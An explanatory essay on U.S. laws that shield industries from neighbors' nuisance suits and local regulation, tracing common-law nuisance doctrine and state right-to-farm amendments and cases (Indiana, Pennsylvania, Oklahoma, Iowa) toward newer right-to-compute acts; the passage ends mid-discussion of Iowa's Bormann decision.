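# Laws that shield industries from local objection: from right-to-farm statutes to right-to-compute acts

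## How neighbors can object to a land use, and how a statute can stop them

Right-to-farm laws are state statutes that limit nuisance suits, and often local ordinances, against agricultural operations. American legislatures began passing them in the late 1970s, when suburbs were spreading into farm country and farmers feared that the newcomers would sue over smells, dust and noise. Every state now has one. Many came to cover concentrated animal feeding operations (CAFOs), large facilities that confine livestock and meet federal size or discharge criteria. Diamond, Ashwood and colleagues (2022) argue in *Agricultural Exceptionalism, Environmental Injustice, and U.S. Right-to-Farm Laws* that in practice the laws moved power from rural communities to industrial agriculture. In the 2020s several legislatures wrote similar protections for cryptocurrency mines, and then for computing in general,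 while residents in many places were fighting new data centers.

All of these laws take away rights or powers that neighbors or local governments would otherwise have. Defenders say nobody will invest in a barn or a server hall if a jury can close it later. Opponents say the laws let companies damage their neighbors' land without paying for it. Judging between them requires knowing what protections neighbors had before these laws. Those protections came from the common law, the rules judges developed case by case, and from land-use regulation, which lets a county or city refuse a project before construction begins.

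### Private nuisance

The classic case is Aldred's Case, decided in England in 1610. William Aldred of Norfolk sued his neighbor Thomas Benton for putting a pigsty in a small orchard beside Aldred's hall and parlor, and for stacking wood so high that it blocked the windows. A jury found for Aldred. Benton asked the judges to set the verdict aside, arguing that people need pigs for food and that nobody should have so delicate a nose that he cannot bear their smell. The judges refused. Sir Edward Coke, who sat on the case and published the report of it, compared the sty to a limekiln, which is good and profitable but whose owner must still answer for it if the smoke makes the house next door unlivable. He relied on the Latin maxim *sic utere tuo ut alienum non laedas* (use your own property so as not to injure another's). Under Aldred's Case, a householder could sue over lost air and light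 but not over the loss of a fine view, which counted as a mere delight.

Lawyers now call Aldred's kind of injury a private nuisance, a substantial and unreasonable interference with a neighbor's use and enjoyment of land, for which the neighbor can sue. (A public nuisance injures rights that everyone shares, such as the use of a road.) In 2007, for example, a pipeline company switched on a compressor station in rural Denton County, Texas, across the road from Andrew and Shannon Gardiner's 95-acre ranch. The station had four diesel engines, each bigger than a mobile home, and at least one usually ran all day and all night. One neighbor compared the noise to a locomotive sitting on his driveway. The company built a partial enclosure and sound walls on three sides, but left the side facing the ranch open until shortly before the trial. A jury found that the nuisance had cut the ranch's market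 value by more than $2 million. An appeals court thought the evidence of negligence was too weak and ordered a new trial. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Texas upheld that order and restated the whole doctrine in *Crosstex North Texas Pipeline, L.P. v. Andrew Gardiner and Shannon Gardiner*.

According to the court, the interference must be more than trivial, and its effects must be unreasonable for a person of ordinary sensibilities, so a claim fails if the effects bother the neighbor only because of unusual sensitivity. The neighbor does not have to show that the company's use of its land was unreasonable. A legal business can still be a nuisance, because private nuisance law, in the court's view, exists to decide when an owner must stop a lawful use or pay for it.

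The company must still have caused the interference intentionally, negligently, or through abnormally dangerous activity. It is enough for intent that the company knows the noise is reaching the ranch or is substantially certain to reach it. A company that keeps its engines running after months of complaints will have trouble denying that it knew.

A jury usually decides whether the interference is bad enough, and the Supreme Court of Texas listed ten factors to consider, without ranking them. They include the character of the neighborhood, whether others nearby do the same thing, how useful each side's activity is to society, how severe, frequent and lasting the harm is, which side could more easily bear the burden of stopping or reducing it, and who was there first. Industries' best argument for a statute that settles the matter is that a company cannot predict how a jury will weigh these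 factors.

Other states give the usefulness of the business more weight. Many follow the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential 1979 summary of American law. Open Casebook's *Nuisance*, a law school textbook chapter, explains that under the Restatement an intentional interference is unreasonable if either the gravity of the harm outweighs the usefulness of the conduct, or the harm is serious and the business could afford to compensate everyone it injures and still carry on. The second test matters for large facilities because it makes even a very valuable one liable for the damage it does. Taking care does not excuse a business either. A New Mexico appeals court, in an opinion on NMOneSource, upheld a finding against a plant whose owners said they had taken steps to reduce its effects and had met the demands of city and state officials.

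### What a neighbor can win

A neighbor who proves a nuisance can ask for an injunction, a court order to stop or change the activity, or for damages, or for both. (There is also an old right of self-help, which is not much use against a compressor station.)

Companies fear injunctions, and judges have grown reluctant to grant them. New York courts once did so almost automatically when the harm was substantial, but that changed with *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* in 1970. A cement plant near Albany, with more than $45 million invested and over 300 employees, was covering its neighbors in dust, and the trial court put their total permanent loss at $185,000. New York's highest court let the plant stay open, ordering an injunction that would dissolve once the company paid the neighbors for their permanent loss. Judge Jasen dissented, arguing that the majority was "licensing a continuing wrong"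 and that the company would have no reason to clean up after it had paid. The majority expected the risk of paying to spur research into better dust control.

Iowa judges also compare the hardship on each side before closing a concentrated animal feeding operation (CAFO), as Hines (2026) explains in *Where Does Iowa Nuisance Law Stand After Garrison v. New Fashion Pork*. The comparison tends to favor the CAFO, because it matters to the local economy and usually has no other affordable way to handle its waste.

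The remaining remedy is money. Compensatory damages make up for losses to the land and to the people who live there. If the nuisance is permanent, the landowner recovers the fall in market value. If it is temporary, Texas courts, for instance, award the rental or use value lost so far. Damages for personal losses cover medical bills, lost wages, nights spent elsewhere, and the annoyance and discomfort of living with the smell or noise. In a poor rural area with cheap houses, these can be worth far more than the damages for the land.

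Courts can also award punitive damages, which are meant to punish especially bad conduct and deter others from it. Hines reports that lawyers in farm nuisance cases routinely ask for them and very rarely get them. Before the legislature intervened, though, Iowa neighbors who sued CAFOs over odor usually won something.

### Who was there first

At common law, someone who buys a house beside a pig farm can generally still sue over the pigs, though people who haven't studied the subject tend to think the buyer has no right to complain. The farmer can raise the defense that the buyer came to the nuisance, but according to Open Casebook, the order of arrival is generally a factor to balance and does not by itself bar the suit. If it did, the first pig farmer in a district could fix the use of all the surrounding land forever without buying any of it.

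*Spur Industries v. Del E. Webb Development Co.*, a 1972 Arizona case, involved a developer that built homes near existing cattle feedlots. The feedlots had stood west of Phoenix since 1956. In 1959 Del Webb bought some 20,000 acres of farmland nearby for $750 an acre, considerably less than land close to the city cost, and started building a retirement community, Sun City. As the houses spread south toward the cattle, they became hard to sell. Webb sued Spur, whose feedlot had also grown, from about 35 acres to 114. According to the Arizona Republic (1972), the state supreme court would have felt justified in denying Webb relief for coming to the nuisance if the company had been the only one injured. But thousands of residents had moved in, so the court closed the feedlot and made Webb pay a reasonable share of what the closure cost Spur. A law review note by Collins called this a new twist,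 since a court would ordinarily have awarded only damages or an injunction.

Right-to-farm laws were supposed to protect farms like the one in *Spur*, which was there before the suburb reached it. It is less clear whether the laws have stayed limited to that situation. A CAFO built beside a family's hundred-year-old farmhouse is the opposite case, because the neighbors were there first.

### Zoning, permits and the police power

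Neighbors usually bring a nuisance suit after the harm has begun, but zoning lets them object beforehand. A zoning ordinance divides a county or city into districts and sets which uses each district allows by right, which it excludes, and which need a conditional-use permit. A local board considers each permit application at a public hearing, where neighbors can testify. The board can refuse the permit or approve it with conditions, such as a minimum distance from houses or a limit on nighttime noise. For most people this is the easiest way to object, since it takes an evening and no lawyer. Many rural counties have no zoning, though, so a lawsuit may be the neighbors' only option there. Complying with zoning counts in a business's favor in a nuisance suit but does not shield it from one.

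Governments zone land under the police power, their general authority to protect health, safety and welfare. The United States Supreme Court accepted zoning as a use of that power in 1926, in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty*, and said it would strike down such rules only if they were clearly arbitrary. Judges now review most economic and land-use legislation under an even more lenient test, rational basis review, which upholds a law if it is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose. Most laws pass this test. The challenger carries the burden of proof, and courts will often accept a purpose that the legislators never mentioned.

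The police power belongs to the states, and a county or city has only the powers its state gives it. Under the strict version of this rule, which the Iowa judge John Dillon stated in 1868, a local government has only the powers that the state expressly grants, those the grant necessarily implies, and those it cannot function without. Many state constitutions have since given cities, and sometimes counties, broader authority over local affairs, known as home rule, but a legislature can usually still override them on matters of statewide concern. When a higher government's law displaces a lower government's rules in this way, lawyers call it preemption. So a county board that turns down a hog barn or a data center is using authority that the state gave it and can usually change.

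### Four ways to weaken an objection

Suppose the Millers have lived for fifteen years in a house worth $300,000. Half a mile away, a company plans a large building with cooling fans that will run day and night. If no special statute prevents it, the Millers can speak at the permit hearing and ask the county for a noise limit. If the building goes up anyway and the noise is bad, they can sue. Suppose they have a 70% chance of winning, and a jury that sided with them would award $60,000 for the fall in the house's value and $150,000 for the family's lost sleep and discomfort. The suit is then worth $147,000 to them on average, before their own costs.

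A legislature can bar the suit by granting statutory immunity, which removes a claim the common law would otherwise allow. Right-to-farm statutes mainly do this, usually with conditions about how long the operation has run or whether it obeys other laws. Where the immunity applies, the Millers can't get an injunction or either kind of damages. They also lose their bargaining power. Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, in a 1972 article that Open Casebook excerpts, pointed out that where the law finds no nuisance, the only way to stop the pollution is to pay the polluter to stop. One neighbor might manage that, but ten thousand would struggle to because each would rather let the others pay. An immunity statute leaves the hearing and the county noise limit in place unless it covers those too.

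A statute can also stop neighbors more subtly, by leaving the right to sue in place but reducing what a suit is worth. If it confines the Millers to lost property value, their best case drops from $210,000 to $60,000, and the average value of the suit from $147,000 to $42,000. A lawyer working for a third of the award would earn $20,000 instead of $70,000, and few would take a trial full of acoustic experts for that. If the statute also makes losing plaintiffs pay the company's legal bill, and that bill is $200,000, the Millers' three-in-ten chance of owing it costs them $60,000 on average. They would probably win, but suing would lose them an average of $18,000.

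Preemption limits what the county can do for the Millers. The state declares that counties may not regulate this kind of facility, or that they must approve any project that meets state standards. The permit hearing disappears or becomes a formality, and the noise limit is void. The Millers can still sue for nuisance, but by the time they have something to sue over, the company has spent its money. A judge who compares hardships, as in *Boomer*, will then weigh the harm to the Millers against a very large loss to the company.

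The newest approach lets the county keep its powers but makes them risky to use. If a company challenged the noise limit, a court would ordinarily apply rational basis review, and the company would most likely lose. Right-to-compute laws, state statutes enacted in 2025 or later, instead require government limits on owning or using computing resources to meet something like strict scrutiny. Courts use strict scrutiny for laws that burden fundamental rights such as speech, or that classify people by race. The government has to prove that the measure is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and it often fails. The Millers' county could still adopt a noise limit, but it would have to defend it with evidence, possibly against a company with a far larger legal budget. A cautious county attorney might advise against trying. The Millers' own suit is probably unaffected because the law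 restricts government, though a company could argue that a judge's injunction is also a government limit.

Once a statute has closed their other options, the Millers can still challenge the statute itself. Their best argument is that it is a taking, a government appropriation of private property for which the constitution requires compensation. The simplest example is a state seizing a field for a road, but courts have also found takings where the owner kept the land and a regulation went too far, or where the state forced the owner to put up with a physical intrusion. On this theory, an immunity statute gives the company a permanent right to send its noise or stench across the Millers' land without compensating them. Judge Jasen made a similar objection to *Boomer*, even though the neighbors there were compensated. He thought a private company should not be able to buy such a right against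 the owner's will for its own gain.

If the taking argument fails, a court will usually apply only rational basis review. The Millers would then have to show that shielding the industry has no reasonable connection to any legitimate purpose, which is hard because protecting jobs or the food supply will nearly always be enough. Under a right-to-compute law, by contrast, a county defending a noise rule would bear the burden of justifying it.

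## Right-to-farm laws and their extension to large animal operations, 1979–2017

North Carolina and Washington passed the first right-to-farm laws on March 26, 1979 (Malanson 2020, *Returning Right-To-Farm Laws to Their Roots*). By 1982 similar laws covered most of the country. They addressed the problem in *Spur*, where houses had spread toward an existing feedlot. People who had lived in the area before a feedlot arrived could generally still sue. Over the next thirty-odd years legislatures loosened the conditions for protection, and in some states a farmer can now replace a soybean field with a barn for thousands of hogs and keep the field's legal protection.

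### The fear of losing farmland

In the 1970s, Americans were moving out of the cities and building on farmland. Nearly 40% of the homes they built that decade were on large rural lots. Farmers wanted more land too, because foreign demand for their crops was rising sharply. They brought almost 60 million more acres under crops during the decade, according to Resources for the Future's *A Shortage of Agricultural Land*. GAO's 1979 report to Congress, *Preserving America's Farmland*, cited estimates that cities and other uses were taking 3 to 5 million acres a year, roughly half of it prime farmland.

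USDA and the Council on Environmental Quality agreed in June 1979 to study how much farmland the country had, why it was losing it, and how to keep it, according to the preface to their *National Agricultural Lands Study*. The final report came out in January 1981, and the Christian Science Monitor's *US can keep feeding much of world* summarized the findings the next month. The study projected that demand for American farm products would grow by 60 to 85 percent between 1980 and 2000, and that meeting it would take 84 to 143 million more acres of the main crops. It also found that the country was losing 3 million rural acres a year, including 1 million of its 346 million acres of prime farmland. At that rate the prime farmland would last more than three centuries, so the alarm depended heavily on the forecast of demand.

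By August 1981 the same newspaper had printed a rebuttal, *Is there a farmland crisis?*, which objected that the 3-million figure included land nobody had ever farmed or ever would have. It put the conversion of actual and potential cropland at 875,000 acres a year between 1967 and 1975. Buttino (2012), in *An Empirical Analysis of Agricultural Preservation Statutes*, still gives about 3 million acres a year and attributes all of the conversion to housing.

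The study can't have prompted the first right-to-farm laws, because North Carolina and Washington acted before the agencies commissioned it, but it did appear while other states were writing theirs. Neither set of figures shows that nuisance suits were driving farmers off the land. Farmers can sell to developers without ever having been sued, and a limit on suits keeps land in farming only if a suit, or the fear of one, would have led the farmer to sell. Alexander Reinert, whose 1998 article Malanson draws on, complained that the laws lacked empirical justification.

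Legislatures had other ways to protect farmland. Some states set aside agricultural districts or zones, but this took time and political effort while the conflicts continued. Massachusetts and New York bought the development rights to farms, which cost money. Limiting nuisance suits cost the state treasury almost nothing, which probably explains some of its popularity.

### What the first laws protected

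In the preamble to *An Act to Protect Agricultural Operations from Nuisance Suits Under Certain Circumstances* (1979), the North Carolina General Assembly wrote that when nonagricultural uses spread into farming areas, farms "often become the subject of nuisance suits", some have to close, and other farmers hesitate to invest in improvements. The preambles of the Indiana and Pennsylvania laws repeat this passage almost word for word, including the stated purpose of reducing the loss of agricultural resources.

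Under the main rule, a farm that had run for more than a year could not become a nuisance "by any changed conditions in or about the locality thereof", provided it "was not a nuisance at the time the operation began".

Whether the act protected a farm depended mostly on the words "changed conditions." Suppose a dairy opens in 1950 among other farms and bothers nobody. In 1985 a developer builds forty houses across the road, and the new residents sue over the smell. The act bars the suit because the locality has changed and the dairy hasn't. Now suppose a company puts up a hog barn near the Millers, from the earlier example, who already lived there. The barn is the only change in the locality, so the company can't use the act as a defense if the Millers sue. The year in the North Carolina act was the time a farm had to operate before it gained any protection from newcomers, not a deadline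 for suits by neighbors who were there first.

The protection did not cover nuisances caused by negligent or improper operation, and anyone could still recover damages for polluted streams or flooded land. The legislators also voided local ordinances that would declare a protected farm a nuisance, except where the farm was already inside city limits. Other states later went much further in overriding local ordinances.

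Two features of the act mattered later. It defined an agricultural operation to include "any facility" producing crops, livestock or poultry for commercial purposes, with no limit on size. It also did not specify what happens when a protected farm grows. The feedlot in *Spur* had grown while the houses approached, and lawyers could argue either way about whether such a farm was still the one that "was not a nuisance" when it began.

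### Confinement and contracts

In 1982, when the first wave of laws was nearly complete, the United States had 2.24 million farms on 987 million acres. Diamond and colleagues report that by 2017 it had lost nearly 10% of those farms and almost 100 million acres. Since both fell by about a tenth, the average farm stayed at roughly 440 acres. But Buttino found that in New York, Nebraska and Minnesota, the numbers of large and small farms rose between the late 1980s and 2007 while the number of medium-sized farms fell.

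The change was greater in animals than in acres, as court records from farms that neighbors sued show. In Hendricks County, Indiana, Richard Himsel and his father used to keep about 200 hogs and 200 cattle at a time beside their house. In 2013 relatives of his opened two buildings nearby that hold 4,000 hogs each. The Obert family of Gibson County, Indiana, kept about 100 dairy cows on their original farm and had about 760 after an expansion that the state permitted in 2010. A Pennsylvania poultry house opened in November 1993 with 122,000 laying hens. Because these farms were disputed, they are weak evidence about the typical farm, but they are the kind at issue in arguments over right-to-farm laws.

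Farmers keep animals in these numbers by confining them in buildings and storing the manure as liquid, usually in a pit or an open lagoon, until they can spread it on fields. One site can produce more waste than a small city, and it smells much more than a farm where 200 hogs live outdoors.

Ownership also changed. Under a typical contract, a company owns the animals and a local farmer, the contract grower, owns the buildings and does the work. The Himsel relatives formed a company called 4/9 Livestock, which agreed to raise hogs for Co-Alliance, an Indiana farm cooperative. Co-Alliance delivered young hogs and collected them fully grown about six months later. 4/9 Livestock borrowed a seven-figure sum from PNC Bank for the buildings. If a court had closed the buildings, Co-Alliance could have sent its next batch of hogs elsewhere, but the family would still have owed the bank.

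### Why farm organizations wanted changes

Before the amendments, a farmer who expanded or switched products risked losing the protection. Indiana's original 1981 law applied only if there had been no significant change in a farm's hours or type of operation. Courts protected established hog farms under this law, and in *Shatto v. McNulty* (1987) an appeals court observed that "so long as the human race consumes pork, someone must tolerate the smell". But in *Wendt v. Kerkhof* (1992) the same court refused to protect a farmer who had grown grain for decades and switched to hogs five years after the plaintiffs became his neighbors.

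Farm organizations objected that no farm can stay the same for forty years. Indiana Farm Bureau's *Right to Farm Act* (2019) praises the current law because it lets a farmer switch from dairy cows to hogs, or from soybeans to turkeys, and keep the protection. The group's president, Randy Kron, said the aim was to protect farmers from "unwarranted nuisance suits". A dairy farmer who adds thirty cows to stay in business has a reasonable complaint if the residents of a new subdivision can use that expansion to defeat the defense that the farm was there first.

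Debt was the other reason. A grower borrows before the first animal arrives, and if the law protects a barn only after it has run for a year, the neighbors can sue while the loan is at its largest. Pennsylvania legislators gave this as their reason for amending their law in 1998. Indiana's lenders evidently worried too, since the Indiana Bankers Association filed a brief supporting 4/9 Livestock when its neighbors sued. *Court of Appeals Upholds Family Farm Operations*, published by Plews Shadley Racher & Braun, the firm that represented the defendants, quotes a statement by Kevin Still, the head of Co-Alliance, calling the law important to Indiana's agricultural economy. Growers carry the risk of the buildings, but the companies that own the animals also benefit from the protection because they need growers who are willing to borrow.

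In North Carolina, changes to the law came more directly in response to lawsuits. According to NC State Extension's *North Carolina's Right to Farm Law After Smithfield Litigation*, the legislature has repeatedly updated the law when lawsuits exposed a weakness in it, because pork and poultry matter so much to the state's economy.

These are decent arguments for letting a farm grow after the suburb arrives, but they're much weaker against a neighbor who was living there before the farm grew. A legislature could have protected the dairy with its thirty extra cows and still let the Millers sue over a new hog barn, by comparing the date of the expansion with the date the neighbor arrived. Malanson proposes something close to this, with immunity only for established farms under pressure from urban growth, and only until they substantially change their nature. Farm groups would likely reply that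 nobody knows in advance what a jury will consider substantial, and that banks won't lend under that uncertainty. Several legislatures settled the question in the farmer's favor by listing changes that don't count as substantial.

### Oklahoma: 1980, 2009 and 2017

Oklahoma's first right-to-farm law, which took effect on October 1, 1980, presumed farming was reasonable only if it followed good agricultural practices and was "established prior to nearby nonagricultural activities". The presumption did not apply if the farm had a substantial adverse effect on public health and safety. A farmer who obeyed federal, state and local rules was presumed to follow good practices and to have no such effect, which made the exception harder for a neighbor to use.

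Oklahoma's legislature left its right-to-farm law almost untouched until 2009. *Oklahoma's 2009 Right-to-Farm Amendment* (Goeringer 2010) describes what changed that November. The legislature kept the old paragraph and added a new one after it, which bars nuisance suits against a farm that has lawfully operated for two years. The new paragraph does not require the farm to have been there before the plaintiff. The two years run from the date farming began on the land, and expanding the facilities or adopting new technology does not restart the period. Legislators also rewrote the definition of agricultural activities to include new pens and barns, even ones that don't adjoin the existing farm.

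Goeringer argues that the two-year limit is a statute of repose. An ordinary statute of limitations starts running when the plaintiff has a claim, typically on the day of the injury, but a statute of repose starts at a fixed event, such as the completion of a building, and can expire before anyone has been hurt. The difference matters to neighbors of a farm that expands. Suppose a house was built in 1950 beside woodland that the owner first cleared and planted in 1970, and the owner of the field put up hog barns in 2012. Under the 1980 law the house came first, so the hog farmer has no presumption to rely on and a jury decides. On a literal reading of the 2009 text, the neighbors' time to sue ran out in 1972, 40 years before the barns were built.

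An Oklahoma judge might not accept that result, because the statute still contains the paragraph that favors farms established first. That paragraph would have little effect if every farm became immune after two years anyway. Goeringer notes the possible conflict between the two paragraphs.

The 2017 act made smaller changes. The 2009 text that Goeringer reprints already let a farm keep its original date when it expanded, although Diamond and colleagues credit that rule to the 2017 act. The new provisions let a farm also keep its date if the owner stops farming for up to three years or takes part in a government agricultural program, as the version in the National Agricultural Law Center's *States' Right-To-Farm Statutes* shows. The bill passed 89 to 0 in the House and 43 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2017).

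### Indiana: the 2005 amendment and two lawsuits

Indiana kept the North Carolina wording about changed conditions and the one-year waiting period. In 2005 the legislature dropped the requirement that a farm keep the same hours. It kept the rule against a significant change in the type of operation, but listed changes that would not count: converting from one kind of agriculture to another, changing the farm's ownership or size, joining or leaving a government program, and adopting new technology. An appeals court later said that after this amendment "it is difficult to imagine what would constitute a significant change."

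The first important test was *Parker v. Obert's Legacy Dairy*, which the Court of Appeals decided in 2013 (the opinion is on the Animal Legal & Historical Center's website). Glenn and Phyllis Parker lived in a house that Glenn built in 1972 on land his mother acquired in 1934. He farmed around it as a hobby until 2005, then leased the fields to a neighbor. The Oberts had farmed in the county since 1830. In 2009 they told their neighbors they planned a large new dairy on a 67-acre tract next to the Parkers, where they had grown feed for their cows. Parker wrote to the state environmental agency objecting to a "factory-like 'mega-farm'". The agency issued the permit in March 2010, and the Parkers sued in June 2011, within a year of the new dairy's opening.

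The neighbors lost without a trial. They argued that the new dairy stood on a separate tract and should have its own starting date, but the court treated all the Oberts' land as one operation, so the statute's one-year period had ended generations earlier. They also argued that going from 100 cows to 760 was a significant change. The court agreed that the growth was substantial but held that the statute did not count a change in size as significant. Finally, the neighbors argued that the legislature could not have meant to bar suits by people who had lived there for forty years, but the court found no support for that in the statute.

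The law protects farms from changed conditions in the neighborhood, and the Parkers' own history also made it unclear what had changed. The trial judge reasoned that the Parkers themselves had changed, because they had stopped farming. Their home was now a nonfarm residence "extending" into an agricultural area, just as if they had moved in from the city. The judge conceded that they hadn't moved to the nuisance as people usually understand the phrase.

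*Thinking of expanding your farm?* (2013), from the Oberts' lawyer at Janzen Law, warns farmers not to assume that the act applies. Yet the next big case went further than *Parker*.

Samuel Himsel and his two sons, lifelong farmers in western Hendricks County, built the two hog buildings in 2013 on family land at Danville that had been used for crops since at least 1941. The hogs arrived that October. Richard and Janet Himsel lived close by in a 1926 farmhouse, on the farm where Richard grew up. Robert and Susan Lannon lived in a house built in 1971. All four were used to farm smells, and another farmer had for years spread hog manure within twenty feet of Richard and Janet's home. In October 2015 the two couples sued over smells they called extreme. Their expert estimated that the hog buildings had cut the value of the two homes by about half or more.

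In *Himsel v. Himsel* (2019), the Court of Appeals of Indiana acknowledged that under the law before 2005, the switch from crops to hogs would have made the defense unavailable, as it had in *Wendt*. The neighbors conceded that the 2005 list defeated that argument. They relied instead on the condition that the operation must not have been a nuisance when it began on the site, and argued that an 8,000-hog CAFO would certainly have been a nuisance in 1941.

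The judges rejected this comparison. They reasoned that if the farmer had to show that this particular CAFO would have been acceptable in 1941, hardly any CAFO could pass the test and the protection would be worthless. They asked instead whether hog farming, or CAFOs generally, would have been a nuisance there when farming began, and concluded that it would not. The conditions that had changed since 1941 were the neighbors' houses. The Lannons built theirs in 1971, and Richard and Janet's farmhouse became a nonfarm residence in 2000, when they retired and sold most of their land. The court acknowledged that, under the act, coming to the nuisance "now encompasses coming to the potential future nuisance".

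This seems to me far from the idea that a buyer should accept what is plainly there. Someone who buys a house beside a feedlot can smell it, and probably pays less. Nobody in 1971 could have discounted the Lannons' lot for hogs that arrived forty-two years later. The neighbors warned that on this reading a company could put a CAFO of any size wherever anyone had ever farmed. The judges answered, "We are not so sure", and pointed to the permits and rezoning that a CAFO needs. 4/9 Livestock had needed the county to rezone 58 acres. Richard had spoken against it at the hearing, the county had approved it unanimously, and none of the neighbors had appealed. The court thought they had made a mistake by waiting to sue. That is a fair point in Hendricks County, which has zoning and a public hearing, but neighbors in a county without zoning would have no rezoning to contest.

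A neighbor in Indiana can still get past the defense in some cases. The law does not cover negligent operation, but the negligence must cause the nuisance, so a broken rule that didn't cause the smell is not enough. The *Himsel* court refused to treat the choice of a bad location as negligence or to let the neighbors relabel the smell as a trespass. It also rejected their claim that the law was unconstitutional. Indiana courts have held that the act doesn't apply when one farm harms another farm's business, as when a virus spread from one company's hogs to a neighbor's. This exception depends more on the kind of harm than on the plaintiff's occupation, so a farmer can sue over sick hogs, but a farmer who complains about the smell in the kitchen is in the same position as the Lannons.

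### Pennsylvania: a manure plan as a shield

Pennsylvania's law bars a nuisance suit if the farm has operated lawfully for at least a year and the conditions neighbors complain about are normal farming and have stayed substantially the same. Neighbors could therefore sue during a new barn's first year of operation. In 1998 the legislature removed that one-year wait for farmers who get a state commission to approve a nutrient management plan before the expanded facility starts up. The plan sets out where, when and how much manure the farmer will spread. Legislators hoped the change would also persuade more farmers to write such plans, which protect streams.

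The Dagostin family had run Will-O-Bett Farm in Luzerne County since 1955, first with dairy cows and later with beef cattle and a few other animals. In 2011 they decided to raise hogs from about 60 pounds to 270 for Country View Family Farms, which would own the animals. The township approved the project after a public hearing, and the state approved the manure plan in May 2012. The new barn covered 40,000 square feet and held up to 4,800 hogs above a 1.8-million-gallon manure pit. The first hogs arrived in January 2013. More than a hundred neighbors sued in 2014 and 2015 over the smell of manure spread on the fields. The neighbors alleged that the family spread more than 90,000 gallons in one day in 2014, as much as the family claimed to have spread in all of 2013.

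The dispute was over what counted as the farm. The neighbors said the operation was the CAFO, which was new rather than expanded and so did not fit the 1998 rule about expanded facilities. The trial judge also treated the CAFO as the operation but dismissed their suits anyway. In *Burlingame v. Dagostin* (2018), the Superior Court of Pennsylvania made the first definitive ruling on the point, holding that the operation was Will-O-Bett Farm, which had been running since 1955. The state's Farm Bureau had urged that reading in an earlier case. Under the court's ruling, the hog barn was an expansion of a sixty-year-old farm, and because the approved plan covered it, the neighbors could not sue.

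The neighbors' complaint was the smell, which the plan did not address. The statutory definition concerns crop production and water quality. The judges wrote that they did "not doubt that Plaintiffs are legitimately aggrieved", but said that weighing the smell against farm investment was the legislature's job. They also noted that the spreading took place on 8 to 12 days each spring and about half as many in the fall. Judge Strassburger, who wrote the opinion, calculated in a footnote that each hog had at most eight and a third square feet. He added that the law was no attempt to save the traditional family farm and called it "a paean to agribusiness."

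Diamond and colleagues say the courts' reading of this law essentially legalizes the pollution that comes with intensive animal farming. This slightly overstates the effect, because the immunity depends on following the plan. The neighbors tried to show that the Dagostins hadn't followed it, using an affidavit from a man whose samples of the farm's runoff contained more bacteria after the switch to hog manure. But they had no expert who could say where the bacteria came from, and they could not name a provision of the plan that the family had broken. Diamond and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that a farmer can secure the immunity before the neighbors know there is anything to object to, unless the neighbors happen to hear of a zoning application.

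### How far the amendments spread

Diamond and colleagues read every state's right-to-farm law as it stood at the end of 2021 and counted the conditions in each. The counts overlap because many statutes contain several conditions.

| Condition in the statute | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Immunity once the farm has operated for one year | 24 |
| Immunity despite a change in the locality | 24 |
| Immunity if the farm was there first | 23 |
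| Immunity despite new technology | 15 |
| Immunity despite a change in boundaries or size | 14 |
| Immunity despite a different product | 13 |
| Immunity despite a break in farming | 13 |
| No immunity if the farm was a nuisance when it began | 19 |
| Farm must follow generally accepted practices | 37 |

Eight states use periods other than a year, including Minnesota, New York and Oklahoma, which use two years. Roughly two-thirds of the states set some such period, while fewer than a third expressly protect a farm that changes size. Indiana's list puts it in that minority. But where a statute has no such list, judges decide, and Diamond and colleagues report that courts commonly protect a farm that has changed greatly as long as the land was farmed in some way before.

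State laws vary widely. A Mississippi farm that has existed for a year has what the statute calls an "absolute defense", with no exception for fundamental change. Michigan protects farms through changes of owner, size, product and technology if they follow state-approved practices. Kansas lets a farmer add animals "reasonably" as long as the farm obeys environmental laws. In 2013, North Carolina legislators adopted a list like Indiana's, under which changes of ownership, size, product or technology do not count as a "fundamental change", according to NC State Extension's *North Carolina's "Right to Farm" Response to* (2020).

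A few states limited protection for expanding or large farms. The American Agricultural Law Association's *State Right-to-Farm Provisions* identifies four where an expansion gives the farm a new starting date, so neighbors get another chance to sue if it adds a barn. Minnesota's legislature excluded certain large CAFOs from the protection of its right-to-farm law.

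## Constitutional challenges to farm immunity, 1996–2026

Neighbors who challenge the constitutionality of right-to-farm laws nearly always lose, as Richard and Janet Himsel did in Indiana. As of 2022, Iowa was the only state whose courts had found any part of a right-to-farm immunity unconstitutional, according to the Iowa Supreme Court's opinion in *Garrison v. New Fashion Pork LLP*. In the same opinion, the court withdrew much of the protection it had previously given neighbors.

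### Weinhold, Bormann and the nickel

Iowa's first right-to-farm law, chapter 352 of the state code, let landowners ask their county board of supervisors to designate their land as an "agricultural area". A farm in such an area could not be held a nuisance "regardless of the established date of operation or expansion", even if the neighbors had lived there before the farm. Neighbors could still sue over negligence, violations of state or federal rules, polluted streams, flooded land, or harm that occurred before the designation.

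In *Weinhold v. Wolff* (1996), the immunity did not cover the hog farmer because he had been in business for over a year before he got his designation. The trial judge had also called the immunity an unconstitutional taking, but Justice Lavorato, writing for a unanimous Iowa Supreme Court, did not decide that question. The court upheld damages for the permanent loss in land value and for the neighboring family's medical and other personal harm, as well as the trial judge's refusal to issue an injunction. Hines, a former dean of the University of Iowa's law school, has taught the case for nearly thirty years because it sets out everything a neighbor could win in Iowa when no immunity applied.

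The constitutional question came back two years later, in a case from Kossuth County. In September 1994 a group of landowners there had asked the supervisors to designate 960 acres. The board refused, finding no present or foreseeable development pressure in the area and a "direct and permanent impact" on the neighbors' property rights. The landowners tried again in January 1995, and the board approved the request three to two, with one supervisor deciding by flipping a nickel. Two neighboring couples, the Bormanns and the McGuires, sued. The trial judge found the vote arbitrary, apparently because of the coin flip, but rejected the couples' constitutional arguments, and they appealed. The board's refusal fits the purpose of right-to-farm laws better than its later approval, since no suburb was spreading toward the land.

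The neighbors in *Bormann v. Board of Supervisors* had no odor to complain of yet, so they had to show that the immunity was itself a taking, whatever the farms later did. The Iowa Supreme Court unanimously agreed in 1998, relying on the law of easements.

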